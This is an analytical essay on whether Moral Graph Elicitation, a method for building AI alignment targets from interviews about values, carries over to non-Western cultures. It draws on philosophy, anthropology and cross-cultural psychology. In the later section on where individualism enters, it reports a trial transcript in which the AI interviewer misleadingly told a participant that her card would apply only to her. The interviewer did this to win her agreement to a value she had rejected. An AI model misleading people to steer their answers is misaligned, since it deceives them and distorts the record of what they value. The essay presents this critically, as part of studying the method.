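# Can meaning-based definitions of human values be used across cultures?

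## How the method finds values in meaningful choices

Moral Graph Elicitation (MGE) is a procedure for finding out what a population values, in a form developers can use to train an AI system. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman proposed it in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) and tried it with 500 Americans. It belongs to AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the aims people want them to.

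A language model such as the one behind ChatGPT first learns to predict text. Its developers then train it to behave well, which requires some statement of what good behaviour is. Klingefjord and colleagues call this statement an alignment target. Many developers rely on comparisons, in which paid raters pick the better of two answers. Others write a short list of principles. Klingefjord and colleagues object that it is hard to tell which values lie behind the comparisons, and that principles tend to be vague. For example, one public exercise in writing principles produced "The AI should be fun".

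Their alternative uses a meaning-based definition, in which values are criteria that a person uses in choices and regards as part of living well, not merely as means to something else. The definition draws on the philosophers Charles Taylor and Ruth Chang, who both write about how people weigh options that matter to them. The Meaning Alignment Institute, the research organisation behind the method, reported on the American trial in *OpenAI x DFT* in October 2023. In that report, Edelman and Klingefjord said their goal was one AI model that people all around the world could consider wise. Their evidence comes from one country, so whether the definition and the procedure would work elsewhere is an open question.

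### Slogans, preferences, rules and values

The researchers asked participants what a chatbot should take into account when a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks it what she should do. A participant might answer with a slogan such as "pro-life" or "pro-choice", which indicates their political camp but not what to say to the girl.

A preference ranks outcomes but doesn't record the reasons for the ranking. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same group and others, gives the example of someone who would rather the chatbot recommend keeping the baby than recommend an abortion.

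A rule prescribes an act, such as talking to the local religious leader. The Meaning Alignment Institute suggests that this rule may come from a wish for the girl to have people with experience around her whom she can ask for advice. That wish is much closer to a value in MGE's sense, because someone writing a reply could attend to it. Participants in the trial arrived at criteria of this kind, such as whether the reply encourages the girl to make her own choice without pushing any other agenda, and whether it helps her find people with more life experience. Single words like "freedom" or "tradition" are not specific enough, since two people can both prize freedom and write quite different replies.

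Many criteria people use to make choices are still not values on this definition. Klingefjord and colleagues give the example of someone choosing a restaurant in which to reconnect with a dear friend. The person wants a place that is open and that allows the intimacy they value in a friendship. Only the intimacy counts as a value. To be "not merely instrumental", a criterion must bear on something the chooser wants to "uphold, honor, or cherish", and whether the restaurant is open does not. They concede that the distinction is "a bit vague" and do not defend it. That is reasonable in a paper about a procedure, but the vagueness is a problem for a researcher working in another society, because every later step depends on how people there make the distinction.

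### From a criterion to a moral graph

The method starts from Taylor's definition of values as criteria used in choice that are not merely instrumental. Klingefjord and colleagues found this too loose to collect data with, so they tied it to attention. A person choosing looks at some features of the options and ignores others. Anything the person attends to in this way is an attentional policy. It is a *constitutive attentional policy* if the person also considers attending to it part of living well. In the restaurant case, "signs that we could talk closely here" would qualify, unlike "opening hours".

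A value is a set of constitutive attentional policies that people often use together in the same kind of choice. A *values card* records one value as a title, a short summary and a list of its policies, and the policies define the value. In a short talk that shares the paper's title, *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, Klingefjord told his audience that they could ignore the card's title and description, which the software generates.

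The list of what a person attends to matters because people can mean different things by "honesty". When trying to be honest, one person attends to doubts about a claim that come from the limits of their methods. Another attends to how the listener might misread the words. A third attends to bodily sensations of openness or constriction that show whether they fully endorse what they are saying. All three would tick "honesty" on a questionnaire, but MGE records three different values.

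A *meaningful choice* is one in which constitutive attentional policies play a major role. The chooser sees the choice as bearing on their character or identity, and judges the options as higher or lower, noble or base, or profound or superficial, as well as more or less useful. The interviews depend on people's ability to recall and describe such choices.

The method then compares values. A person considers one value *wiser* than another in a given context if, having learned to choose by the wiser value, they no longer need the other one there. This can happen because the new value clarifies what was really important about the old one, or because it balances the old one with other things that matter. For example, a parent who used to focus on instilling discipline may now try to ignite a child's curiosity. If the parent comes to think that discipline was always about a sense of achievement,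 and that curiosity is a better way to achieve it, the change is a gain in wisdom. If a parent moves from igniting curiosity to fostering a healthy family environment because they have decided that some other good matters, Klingefjord and colleagues call this a shift in focus and do not want to count it. The definition relies only on what a person would say about a particular step in a particular context, not on an ultimate standard such as pleasure or duty.

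A *context* is a short phrase that names a morally relevant aspect of a situation, such as "When advising someone in distress". A *scenario* is the whole situation put to participants, in this case a user's question to a chatbot. A scenario can contain several contexts, and the same context can appear in many scenarios.

A *moral graph* puts these pieces together. It is a network of values cards in which an arrow from one card to another says that people judged the card at the arrowhead wiser in a given context. In the paper's notation the graph is

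$$G_m = (S, C, U, V, E)$$

where S stands for the scenarios, C for the contexts, U for the participants, V for the values and E for the arrows (edges). MGE is the function that produces the graph:

$$\text{MGE}: (S, U) \to (C, V, E)$$

Researchers supply the scenarios and participants, and the method produces contexts, values and arrows. A language model writes the contexts from the scenarios, not from anything supplied by the participants, who see them when they vote. Edelman and colleagues make the disputable claim that this kind of structure is like a grammar, which constrains form while leaving people free to say what they like.

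### The procedure

A participant chooses a scenario, and a chatbot asks what ChatGPT should consider when it responds. Most people answer with a goal, a norm, a rule or a slogan, since few are used to describing what they pay attention to. The chatbot can then ask what the participant attends to when making similar choices. If the participant gives a rule, it can ask what good thing the rule is there to enable. It can also ask for a personal story in which the participant lived by the value or, if no story comes to mind, ask whom the participant admires and what that person would attend to.

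These questions make sense only if something lies behind the rule. The Meaning Alignment Institute admits in a footnote that sometimes nothing does, and that the chatbot then tends to find something else that really matters to the participant. This may be harmless when people hold rules loosely. But if someone cares about obeying the rule for its own sake, the interview could replace that commitment with a related one. This concern is an inference from how the interview works, and nobody has measured how often it happens.

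Once the chatbot has a list of policies, it checks that they are constitutive, and another prompt turns them into a values card, which the participant can edit. To find duplicates, software compares the policies on the new card with those on stored cards, using embeddings (numerical representations of a text's meaning), and asks a language model whether any close match is the same value. The written criteria are strict. Someone following one card must pay attention to exactly the same things as someone following the other, the two cards must be about equally detailed, and the people who wrote them must be willing to accept a common version. If the software finds a match, the participant sees the stored card and says how well it represents them. In the American trial, 95% felt that the merged card represented them well.

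Participants also review other people's cards and select those that would be wise to apply in their own scenario. They selected cards written for that scenario 38.2% of the time and cards written for a different one 38.3%, which Klingefjord and colleagues take as evidence that the cards carry over to new situations. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the software had already picked out the cards closest in theme to the participant's own value, and because cards general enough to fit any scenario would give the same result.

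The arrows in the graph come from transition stories. A language model groups values that might be more or less wise versions of each other. For a move from one value to another, it works out what both are really about, what the move clarifies, and how the old attentional policies change. It uses this to write a short story about someone who makes the move. Each participant reads three stories, chosen to be close to their own concerns, and answers yes, no or not sure when asked whether the person became wiser. If a majority says yes, the graph gains an arrow.

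Accounts of that last rule differ. In its 2023 report, the Meaning Alignment Institute described four possible answers, including one for values that are unrelated or parallel. It removed an arrow if a substantial minority thought the arrow should point the other way, or if answers were spread too widely across the options. Disagreement about direction eliminated only two of the 71 candidate arrows that had enough votes. The 2024 paper describes three answers, a majority rule and a graph of 100 arrows. Anyone who repeats the study has to choose between these versions, and the choice matters more in a population that disagrees more.

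The stories are biased by design. The researchers wrote the prompts to make each transition seem like a plausible gain in wisdom, so that participants would judge wisdom in the intended sense and not just what they liked. They acknowledge that they do not know how much a convincing story can sway people.

### How support travels through the graph

Klingefjord and colleagues find the leading values in each context with PageRank, the algorithm Google's founders devised to rank web pages by the links that point to them. *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, an August 2023 design post by the Meaning Alignment Institute, illustrates the idea with three people, Alice, Betty and Carla, who each have a value. Alice judges Betty's value wiser than her own, and Betty judges Carla's wiser than her own. A simple vote count would tie Betty's and Carla's values at one vote each.

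PageRank breaks the tie by scoring each card on the share of time a wanderer would spend there. The wanderer usually follows an arrow from one card to another but sometimes jumps to a random card. With the standard 85% chance of following an arrow, and a random jump from any card with no outgoing arrow, the scores are about 18% for Alice's value, 34% for Betty's and 47% for Carla's. Alice has in effect supported Carla's value without comparing it with her own.

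The Meaning Alignment Institute defends this by arguing that Alice has called Betty wise about the matter, so Betty's further judgment should count. But Alice endorsed Betty's value, which is not quite the same as endorsing Betty's opinion of other values. The design post treated how far support should travel as an adjustable setting, with a possible trade-off between wisdom and democratic legitimacy. In the later paper, Klingefjord and colleagues say that transitivity seems to hold for at least one step and needs more research beyond that.

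### The American trial

OpenAI funded the trial, which the Institute reported in October 2023 and the paper analysed in 2024. The researchers recruited 500 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. The sample matched the US population in age, sex and political affiliation. GPT-4, which is now an old model, conducted the interviews and wrote the stories. Repeating the trial with a newer model could produce better or worse results.

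Participants chose among three scenarios: the abortion question, a parent asking how to deal with a ten-year-old who refuses to do his homework and spends all his time at the computer, and a request to describe the weapons that rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The median participant took 15 minutes, and 97% of participants reached a values card, including people who began with "Abortion is murder". After merging, the graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with one small cycle, a loop in which each value counts as wiser than the one before it.

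In a survey afterwards, 89.1% of participants said they felt well represented. The researchers also showed each participant their own value beside two others, one voted wiser and one voted less wise, and 89% thought theirs was placed fairly. About three quarters gained respect for other participants. For comparison, the team ran two exercises, each with 300 Americans, on Polis, a platform where people vote on one another's written statements. MGE scored higher on every relevant question.

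These are good results for a first trial, but nearly all of them are self-reports about a pleasant 15-minute interview. Participants who were just being polite or felt flattered would also have said yes. The Meaning Alignment Institute points out that nobody had used a model trained on the graph, and expects satisfaction to fall once such graphs have consequences that some people dislike. One check, though it also relies on self-reports, counts against the simplest worry, that the interview talks ideological people out of their views. A language model rated how ideological each opening answer was, and Klingefjord and colleagues found no correlation between this rating and how well people later thought their values expressed what they cared about.

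### Other countries

Klingefjord and colleagues do not claim to have shown that their method works across cultures. They attribute their all-American sample to cost and write that "it remains to be seen" how well their way of eliciting values would work in very different societies, such as Nigeria, China and the United Arab Emirates. Before collecting any data, the Meaning Alignment Institute wrote in its design post that the system might work better for Europeans and Americans than for Nigerians, because the former speak better English or have more education, or because other groups get frustrated and drop out. The Institute also worried that the method demands introspection that some people practise more than others, and that the chatbot could "lead the witness" by proposing values a participant does not hold.

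The authors state other limits that are not about culture but could matter more in some places than others. They doubt that the method can settle conflicts in which one side must lose, and they expect these conflicts to show up as cycles. They also note that participants say what they themselves would attend to, although the right values for a chatbot in the same position may differ.

Searches of research papers and the wider web found no trial of MGE outside the United States, but they did not cover news reports and may have missed a small or unpublished trial. In October 2023 the Meaning Alignment Institute wanted to run the process globally with 100 scenarios, and said it would need $50,000 for participants and computing. Klingefjord's grant proposal, *Wise AI*, then gave a different next step, which was to generate synthetic data and train an open-source model on it. An undated list of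 the institute's projects includes a large synthetic moral graph in progress but no study in another country, and its list of posts, which runs into 2026, has no title announcing one. In December 2025 Edelman and colleagues still cited only the American sample, and they listed as an open research question whether approaches like MGE can scale to "larger, more diverse populations".

### Three questions about portability

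Portability is how well the method captures what people care about, and whether it means the same thing, in a population other than the one it was built on. Asking whether MGE works in Nigeria, for example, involves three separate questions, and a study could find good results on one and bad results on another.

To answer, people have to understand the scenario, talk to a chatbot about their own choices, and judge a story about a stranger. The 97% completion rate among American participants is evidence only about whether people can do these tasks, and those participants had already signed up to take part in online research.

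A fluent chatbot can lead almost anyone to a well-written card, whether or not the card captures what they care about. The main evidence that the cards were accurate is that 89.1% of participants felt well represented. But answers to that kind of survey question are weak evidence in places where courtesy makes it awkward to tell an interviewer that they have misunderstood. A better test would be whether people recognise the card in choices they have actually made, or whether others who know them do.

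The same answer may mean different things in different populations. Suppose participants in Ohio and in Kano both produce a card about finding wise mentors. The software could merge the two cards, even though one group means an adviser whose advice a person can ignore and the other means an elder whose word carries authority. Both groups might be content with the card. The combined graph would then show an agreement that does not exist, and a model trained on it would have to act on one reading or the other. The American trial compared Republicans with Democrats, who share a country and mostly a language, so it offers very little evidence on whether answers keep their meaning across cultures.

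## Whether the definition presumes an individualist chooser

If software merges the mentor cards from Ohio and Kano, the cause may be poor matching, or the definition may be unable to express the difference between them. If a value is a set of things a person attends to when choosing, an elder's authority can appear on a card only as one more thing for the chooser to consider.

A method can be individualist in its content, by favouring values such as autonomy and self-expression. It can also be individualist in its form, by treating every value, including obedience and family loyalty, as belonging to a separate person who chooses among options. A few cards about tradition would answer the objection about content but not the one about form, because those cards could also treat tradition as one person's choice.

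The meaning-based definition, once Klingefjord and colleagues turn it into a procedure, relies on five assumptions:

1. There was a choice among options.
2. The criteria lie in the person's own attention.
3. People can tell means apart from what is part of living well.
4. Rules, slogans and social pressure are not values, though a value may lie behind them.
5. Values improve through learning that the person would endorse.

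Most of what bears on these assumptions comes from philosophy and anthropology, and almost none of it from trials of MGE.

### The comparison with grammar

Edelman and colleagues compare this kind of definition to a grammar and to a type system, the part of a programming language that stops a program from adding a number to a name. They think researchers can settle how values are built and how they relate to one another, and leave each person or community to decide which values to hold.

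The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Full-Stack Alignment*, a post announcing the paper, describes the approach as taking "a principled stand on the structure of human values", so it isn't presented as neutral. The dispute is about whether that structure suits people who don't see themselves as choosers.

The American trial partly supports the defence. In a table that sorts possible guides for the abortion question, Klingefjord and colleagues put the criterion about finding people with more life experience next to the words "Authority" and "Tradition". An adjacent criterion is about helping the girl see her life through the eyes of someone older. A chatbot that followed these criteria would send her to her elders, so the format can include content that isn't individualist.

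Edelman and colleagues also ask for better ways to represent shared norms, social roles and commitments to other people. They criticise economic models of preference on grounds that many critics of individualism would accept. Bowing in greeting is how one shows respect in some settings, but a preference model has to explain it as a private reward or as a means to some benefit. A model of separate people with separate preferences also misses that people also decide by asking what is appropriate for their role, or by reasoning as members of a group.

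However, MGE also leaves out norms, since it collects only values, and a values card has no field for a role or for a community's acceptance. Edelman and colleagues treat norms as shared rules or expectations, and suggest that a rule may count as a norm because a community practises or accepts it. They acknowledge that the wider family of approaches is "still mostly theoretical", so the better treatment of collective values they ask for has yet to be developed.

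The comparisons with grammar and programming also help the critics. A type system is designed to reject programs that break its rules, and a definition that works the same way would reject some values. Someone who obeys a command only because God gave it would see its rejection as a loss of content, not of form. Grammars also differ between languages. An English sentence normally needs a subject, while a Japanese one often omits it. If every card needs a chooser as its subject, that rule may likewise fit only some cultures.

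### Taylor supports both sides

MGE takes from Charles Taylor the idea of *strong evaluation*, which means judging one's desires as higher or lower, not just stronger or weaker. *Charles Taylor* (In Due Course) presents this as a step beyond the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who held that humans are distinctive in being able to want some desires and want to be free of others. A smoker who wants to lose the craving because cigarettes are expensive meets Frankfurt's condition, while one who finds the craving degrading is also a strong evaluator.

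Taylor holds that human agents can't do without such judgments. *Human agents as strong evaluators* (2008), a book chapter on this claim, explains that a person without any framework of strong evaluations would be in what Taylor calls "an identity crisis". If Taylor is right, people in Kano judge their desires in this way just as people in Ohio do, and a method for finding such judgments isn't imposing a Western assumption. In *Sources of the Self* (1989), he also argues that people become selves only in conversation with others, from whom they learn the language they use to say what matters.

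But critics' best historical argument comes from the same book. Taylor (1994), in *Précis of Sources of the Self*, describes certain understandings of inwardness as "peculiar to the modern West". He begins with Augustine, who thought the road to God lay inward. Descartes turned inwardness towards self-control, and Montaigne towards self-exploration. The Reformation moved the centre of moral life from monks and warriors to ordinary work and family. The Romantics then added the ideal of authenticity, the idea that each person has their own way of being human and must be true to it. Taylor says our understanding of our own agency varies over history and is closely connected to our understanding of our social existence.

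Both claims can be true, because people everywhere may judge some desires to be higher than others while only some of them look inward to find out why. Taylor's claim about human agents covers part of the method, but not its link to attention, which Klingefjord and colleagues took mainly from theories that model a choice as a series of smaller decisions to keep or drop an option. Asking participants to retrace those decisions is asking them to explore themselves. Montaigne would have done this well, but it doesn't follow that a Javanese farmer or a Nigerian trader would.

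### People who say they had no choice

Herbert Fingarette argues in *Confucius: The Secular as Sacred* (1972) that the sayings of Confucius contain no developed idea of choosing between real alternatives. He pictures the Way, the right course of life, as a road without crossroads. A person can follow it or stray from it, but never chooses between two roads. If some people understand their lives this way, asking them about a choice they made is a poor way to find out what they value.

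Other Confucian texts point the other way. Mencius, writing in the fourth century BC, says that he wants both fish and bear's paw, but will take the bear's paw if he can't have both. He likewise wants both life and rightness, but will give up life if he has to choose. He ranks the two options and picks the nobler one, which is a very clear case of what Taylor calls strong evaluation.

People outside East Asia also experience having no choice. Frankfurt called this "volitional necessity" and gave the example of Martin Luther, who supposedly said that he could do no other. Luther could have recanted, so he meant that he couldn't bring himself to, given what he cared about.

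"Choice" can mean only that a person could have done something else, or, in a stronger sense, that they compared alternatives. The definition needs only the weaker sense, since someone who acts without hesitating may still have noticed some things and not others. But the interview relies more on the stronger sense, because someone who never compared alternatives may have little to report, or may invent a deliberation to be helpful. A value can also keep an option from coming to mind, and people find it hard to describe what they did not think of. The next section covers experiments on how often people in different societies experience duty as a choice.

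### Attention and the self

Clifford Geertz, an American anthropologist who worked in Java, Bali and Morocco, made the best-known case against a universal picture of the person. In *From the Native's Point of View* (1974), he writes that the West sees a person as a bounded, unique centre of awareness, emotion, judgment and action, distinct from other people and from society. He calls this "a rather peculiar idea within the context of the world's cultures".

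In Java, Geertz found that people divided the self into inner feeling and outward conduct, and took both to be essentially the same in everyone. They tried to refine each separately, feeling through religious discipline and conduct through etiquette. Geertz describes a young man whose wife, the centre of his life, had suddenly died. The man greeted everyone with a set smile and formal apologies for her absence, while using mystical techniques to try to level out his emotions.

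The young man was attending closely to his feelings, his face and his words, so this case does not show that attention is a foreign concept. But an interviewer might misinterpret what he was doing. The American paper's examples of honesty include a card called "Embodied Authenticity", about speaking and acting in line with one's inner truth. Someone who thinks in those terms would probably see the smile as concealment or a way of coping. To the young man, inner and outer smoothness were both achievements, and neither had to express the other.

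Geertz found that people in Bali consistently tried to mute what was particular to an individual in favour of the person's assigned place in society. They had at least half a dozen kinds of labels to identify one another, including markers of birth order, kinship terms and caste titles. When someone acts from such a place, the criterion they act on seems to belong to the place. Confucian role ethics takes a similar view. Roger Ames, in *Confucian Role Ethics* (2011), and Henry Rosemont, in *Against Individualism* (2015), argue that people consist of the roles they live, such as daughter, teacher and neighbour. On this view, there is no individual apart from the roles who could hold the criteria.

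Melford Spiro, an anthropologist who worked in Burma, argued in a 1993 reply to Geertz that public symbols and doctrines show how a culture describes the self, but not how its members experience themselves. Buddhism teaches that there is no lasting self, yet the Buddhist villagers he knew in Burma thought of themselves as having one and cared what would happen to it in their next life. Some of Geertz's own observations support this argument. In the small Javanese town Geertz studied, destitute peasants discussed free will and labourers had theories about reason and passion. The young widower also seems to have been striving for something he himself thought admirable.

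Spiro's point weakens any inference that people cannot describe what they attend to because their culture has a relational idea of the person. It does not show that they would describe it in the way MGE needs. Role ethics is a weaker objection to the definition than it first appears, because people learn what to notice through their roles. A good daughter notices things about her parents that a stranger would miss, and a card can list them. The card does not record whether those things matter because she cares about her parents or because a daughter owes her parents care.

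Geertz distinguishes "experience-near" concepts, which people use without effort to describe their own lives, from "experience-distant" ones, which specialists use for their own purposes. His example of the first is "love", and of the second, a psychoanalyst's "object cathexis". MGE's term "constitutive attentional policy" is experience-distant. That alone is no objection, since Geertz thinks an analyst needs both kinds. But participants in MGE are asked to approve a description written in MGE's format, and they can do so without being able to check whether it accurately translates their own terms.

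A more general challenge applies to Americans as much as to anyone else. *Beyond Value Elicitation* (2025), a paper on working out what software should do for its users, draws on the anthropologist Arthur Kleinman's idea of a "local moral world". On this account, people often leave their values unspoken until they face uncertainty, conflict or tension, and then construct a moral position instead of uncovering a ranking they already had. An interview about a stranger's abortion might therefore create some of the values it records. MGE partly meets this objection by asking for stories about real decisions, but a 15-minute chat leaves little time to find out what was at stake in them.

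### Acts that are both a means and part of a good life

Saba Mahmood's *Politics of Piety* (2005) is about women in the mosque movement in Cairo, who met to study Islamic texts and become more pious. Many tried to develop qualities such as modesty, patience and submission to God. One of Mahmood's main points is that a woman might start wearing the veil before she felt modest, in order to learn modesty. The veil remained necessary after she had learned it, because wearing the veil was part of what being modest meant.

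In the restaurant example, opening hours are a means and intimacy is a value. The veil is harder to classify. If a chatbot asked one of the women Mahmood describes why she wore it and she said "to become modest", the chatbot could classify the veil as a means and record only the modesty. On a careful reading, the definition doesn't require this, because it excludes only criteria that are *merely* instrumental, and the veil was never merely a means. Mahmood's evidence is therefore a stronger objection to hasty interviewing than to the definition.

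"Living well" is a harder problem because it can mean either having a life that goes well for oneself or living as one ought to. A woman who submits to God because God is owed submission may think she is doing both, or she may not care about the first at all. If the chatbot asks whether an act is "meaningful" or "fulfilling" for her, it assumes the first sense. Klingefjord and colleagues sometimes use broader language, about what a person wants to uphold, honour or cherish, and "honour" more easily covers obligation. The definition is least individualist if "living well" means living as one ought to, but then almost any sincere duty would meet it, including duties that MGE treats as rules.

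### Obedience and social pressure

Klingefjord, Edelman and their colleagues show the strongest traces of individualism when they write about social pressure. Edelman and colleagues object that in preference data, choosing a career over relationships looks the same whether the choice comes from "internal ambition or external social pressure". They want a representation that excludes such pressure, and elsewhere they warn that AI could detach people from a "self-authored life". The worry is understandable, since governments and cults can manufacture enthusiasm. However, sorting motives into internal and external ones assumes that a person has a core that exists before society influences them.

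Mahmood argues that the women she studied worked hard to form their desires through religious norms. She disputes the view that they already had a set of private desires, which the norms then suppressed. She concludes that people can exercise agency by living up to a norm as well as by resisting one. A method that looks beneath a religious rule for what a woman "really" cares about may therefore miss what she has spent years learning to care about.

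Philosophers who defend relational accounts of autonomy accept that relationships shape every part of who a person is, but they still want to distinguish willing deference from subjection, and they disagree about how. Andrea Westlund argues that a person who defers to others can be autonomous if she is ready to answer for her commitments when someone questions them. Marina Oshana argues that a person whose life is under other people's control is not autonomous, even if she gladly accepts it. MGE is much closer to Westlund's view. In MGE, people explain what is good about what they do, and nobody examines their circumstances. MGE can therefore accommodate the women in Cairo better than its language about pressure suggests, but it would also accept a fluent account of what is good about a coerced life.

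In a note on ideology, Klingefjord and colleagues say that people may adopt an ideology because of their values, because of peer pressure, or because they value something quite different from what the ideology is about, such as a "shared cause with others". Including this last reason is an important concession because it lets belonging count as a value. But they treat belonging as something hidden behind a person's stated position, when for many people the position itself is that they stand with their family or congregation.

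The same difficulty affects a prompt from the American trial. Klingefjord and colleagues define a statement as ideological if it aims to justify one social order or political arrangement over another. To score participants' opening answers from 1 to 5, they gave a language model three signs to look for: the answer repeats slogans and ignores the specifics of the question, it makes strong normative judgments about the lives of others, or it aims to persuade the reader. The second sign goes well beyond their definition. A grandmother who says that a good son does not leave his parents to strangers is judging how others live, but she isn't defending a political arrangement.

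The researchers sorted the answers into three groups by score, and used the groups only to check whether people who began ideologically felt less well represented. The scores excluded nobody and changed no cards. But in a place where people usually talk about morality by saying what sons, wives or neighbours should do, most answers could fall in the "very ideological" group. The check would then mostly measure a way of speaking rather than ideology. The problem would be worse if another team used the prompt as a quality filter, because those answers could then be excluded.

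### Learning that the person would endorse

MGE's definition of a wiser value makes individuals the judges of their own progress. In "Person and Community in African Traditional Thought" (1984), the Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti argues that in African traditions a human being becomes a person gradually, by taking part in a community and meeting its obligations, and can fail to become one. He holds that personhood and moral insight both increase with age. On this view, a young man's endorsement of his new values is weak evidence that they are better, because he does not yet have enough moral insight to judge them.

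Kwame Gyekye, a Ghanaian philosopher, thought that Menkiti had gone too far. He agreed that people are born into communities and owe them a great deal, but he argued that they can also evaluate and choose, so they can question and sometimes change what their community does. He cited an Akan proverb that compares a clan to a group of trees that look like one mass from a distance but stand separately up close. The dispute shows that African philosophers themselves disagree about the importance of individual judgment. A researcher who dropped individual endorsement from a Ghanaian study out of respect for local culture would be siding with Menkiti against Gyekye.

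Edelman and colleagues say that a change may count as an improvement from the perspective of either the person who holds the value or the moral community. But MGE has no procedure for judging from the community's perspective, and it would give Menkiti's elders one vote each, like everyone else.

### An eldest son who moves home

Imagine a man of 40 who has left a good job in the city and moved back to his home town to look after his parents. He takes part in an MGE study and picks a scenario in which someone asks a chatbot whether to do the same. "If he's the eldest, he should go home," he types. The chatbot takes this for a rule and asks about a time when he made a similar choice. He tells his own story, and adds that there was nothing to choose. The chatbot then asks what he paid attention to. He mentions his mother's walking and his father's pride. A card in the style of the published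 ones might look like this:

> *Devoted Presence*
>
> Be close enough to my parents to notice what they need, and help without making them feel like a burden.
>
> - CHANGES in my mother's walking or eating that she does not mention
> - DECISIONS that my father can still make for himself
> - TASKS I can take over without embarrassing them
> - A SENSE OF PEACE that comes from being where they need me

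The card is invented, but it is a fair guess at what the method would produce, and it is quite good. It records his skill, which a slogan about filial duty would have hidden. A chatbot advising another carer could use the first three lines immediately. If he read the card, he would probably say it represented him.

The card also leaves out most of what he said. He thinks he had to go because he is the eldest, but the card doesn't mention birth order. He thinks another eldest son in his position would have to go too, but the card describes only him. It presents his parents' claim on him as a need that he notices, and a reader couldn't tell from it that staying in the city was never an option. The final line may not be his. Several of the published cards include a feeling, such as a sense of achievement or of settledness, and a chatbot that asks whether something is meaningful will tend to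 get a feeling in reply. He might have gone home without any sense of peace and considered the duty just as important.

Suppose a woman in Ohio also moved home, because she wanted to spend her parents' last years with them. She could attend to exactly the same things as the son, and the software would then have good reason to merge their two cards. The son could object when he saw the stored card, but only if he noticed what was missing.

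The definition doesn't force this result. If the son attends to what falls to him as the eldest, and thinks that doing so is part of living as one should, this qualifies as a constitutive attentional policy. The card could have a line such as "OBLIGATIONS that fall to me as the eldest and that my brothers cannot meet in my place". To get that line, the chatbot would have to ask about the details of the duty instead of asking what good thing the duty is meant to enable. The definition would still prevent the card from including the claim that other eldest sons are bound in the same way, because a list of what one person attends to can't express a claim about what others owe.

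### Where the individualism enters

A real case in the American trial has a similar structure. The participant whose opening answer scored as the most ideological wrote that the girl should do what Jesus would want, and that abortion is murder. Asked for a personal story, she described a time in college when she thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion, and said her faith had since matured. The chatbot asked what she attended to, and eventually proposed a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs.

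She agreed, as long as the user was a Christian. She believed, based on her Bible, that other religions are false, so encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. The chatbot answered that the card was specific to her and wouldn't guide interactions with all users. That was misleading, since the trial was meant to produce a target for a shared model. She refused again, and the chatbot asked her to think only of her own conversations with ChatGPT. She accepted on that basis, repeated "only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot thanked her for submitting her value.

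She had made a claim about what is true, but the card recorded it as a principle about respecting each user's own beliefs, which she had twice rejected. A developer may have excellent reasons for not wanting a chatbot to tell Buddhists they are wrong, but the card presents the result as her value. The definition didn't require this change, because a believer can attend to "whether this person is turning towards Christ". The change happened in the wording of the interview. Klingefjord and colleagues chose the transcript to illustrate how the process handles an ideological answer, so it can't show how often such changes happen.

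The next change came when the method combined people's judgments. Her card joined a branch of the graph about religion, where the winning value was "Faith-anchored personal growth". Under this value, ChatGPT should consider the individual's personal relationship with their faith and the importance of personal conscience. Klingefjord and colleagues count this as a further reduction in ideology. A Catholic bishop or a Sunni jurist might say instead that the method had favored one view of religion over another, namely the Protestant and Romantic view from Taylor's history.

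A second result suggests that the method of counting can matter as well as the voters. The researchers found 60 conversations in which a participant said she had had an abortion or considered one. "Informed Autonomy" was the most common value in these conversations, appearing in 22%. As the researchers added more participants' judgments, this value rose towards the top under PageRank but slipped slightly under a simple vote count. They present this as a sign that the graph identifies expertise, and they may be right, since these women knew more about the decision than most participants. But this is only one value in one scenario, and American voters may simply admire autonomy. A team working elsewhere should still compare both rankings before it concludes that a population holds individualist values.

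The definition itself is only mildly individualist. It describes values one person at a time, relies on that person's endorsement, and can't record a claim on others. Changing these features would mean adding something to the card, such as a field for the role a person is speaking from. Different questions could preserve much of what the son and the Christian participant lost, and researchers can change how cards are ranked without changing the definition. To find out which step is responsible for the individualism in a given study, researchers can sample people who began with a duty or a command and compare each person's transcript, the card they approved, and the card that won in their branch of the graph.

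## What experiments show about choice, duty and the self

The eldest son who moved home said there had been nothing to choose. An interviewer can treat such answers as exceptions if they are rare, but if most people in a society describe their strongest commitments this way, interviews about choices will keep missing the same kind of value. Psychologists have spent more than thirty years comparing how people in different countries understand choice, duty and the self. Their studies covered mostly North Americans, Indians and East Asians, and none tested MGE, so any conclusion about MGE drawn from them is an inference.

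### Which acts count as choices

Economists usually say that a person makes a choice whenever they pick one of two or more options. In *Cultural variation in choice and its consequences*, a Stanford doctoral thesis, Savani (2010) tested whether ordinary people agree.

Americans reported making more choices in a day than Indians did. This could have been because they lead different lives, so in two further studies the experimenter discreetly got all participants to perform the same series of acts. Americans were still more likely to call the acts choices. They also counted more choices when both groups watched the same video of an actor spending time in his apartment. So the difference comes at least partly from how people describe acts.

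The result that matters most for MGE is that Americans were even more likely to describe important real-life decisions as choices than they were with everyday acts, while Indians were even less likely. MGE interviewers ask about meaningful choices, the kind of decision on which the two groups differ most. An Indian participant might therefore describe something less important that does feel like a choice.

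Savani explains the difference by "models of agency", shared assumptions about where actions come from. He considers it typical in the United States to see actions as coming from the individual's own preferences and goals, and typical in India to see them as responses to other people and their expectations. In his last comparison, which fits this explanation, Indians were more likely to call an act a choice when it involved responding to someone else, while for Americans this made no difference. Questions about how to reply to a person in distress may therefore work better in India than questions about one's own career. A team would need to check this in a pilot, since it rests on a single comparison. All of these differences are statistically significant, which means that chance would rarely produce them, but they could still be small.

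The psychologist Sheena Iyengar found a similar pattern in Japan. *Indecision Making*, an article about her research, recounts that she asked Japanese and American students in Kyoto to write down every choice they made in a day. The Americans included brushing their teeth and hitting the snooze button, but the Japanese students did not think of these as choices. This is less of a problem for MGE, because it does not depend on knowing the values behind such routine acts. People who use the word "choice" more sparingly may even give better examples.

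*Does Deciding Among Morally Relevant Options Feel Like Making a Choice* reports that people who saw a set of options as morally relevant felt less of a sense of choice than people who did not see the same options that way. They also spent less time looking at the option they rejected. This is what one would expect if a value can keep people from seriously considering an option. The study supports MGE's focus on attention, since participants' moral views affected where they looked. But it also suggests that people may feel the least sense of choice when a value matters most to them, which could apply to American interviews as well as Indian ones.

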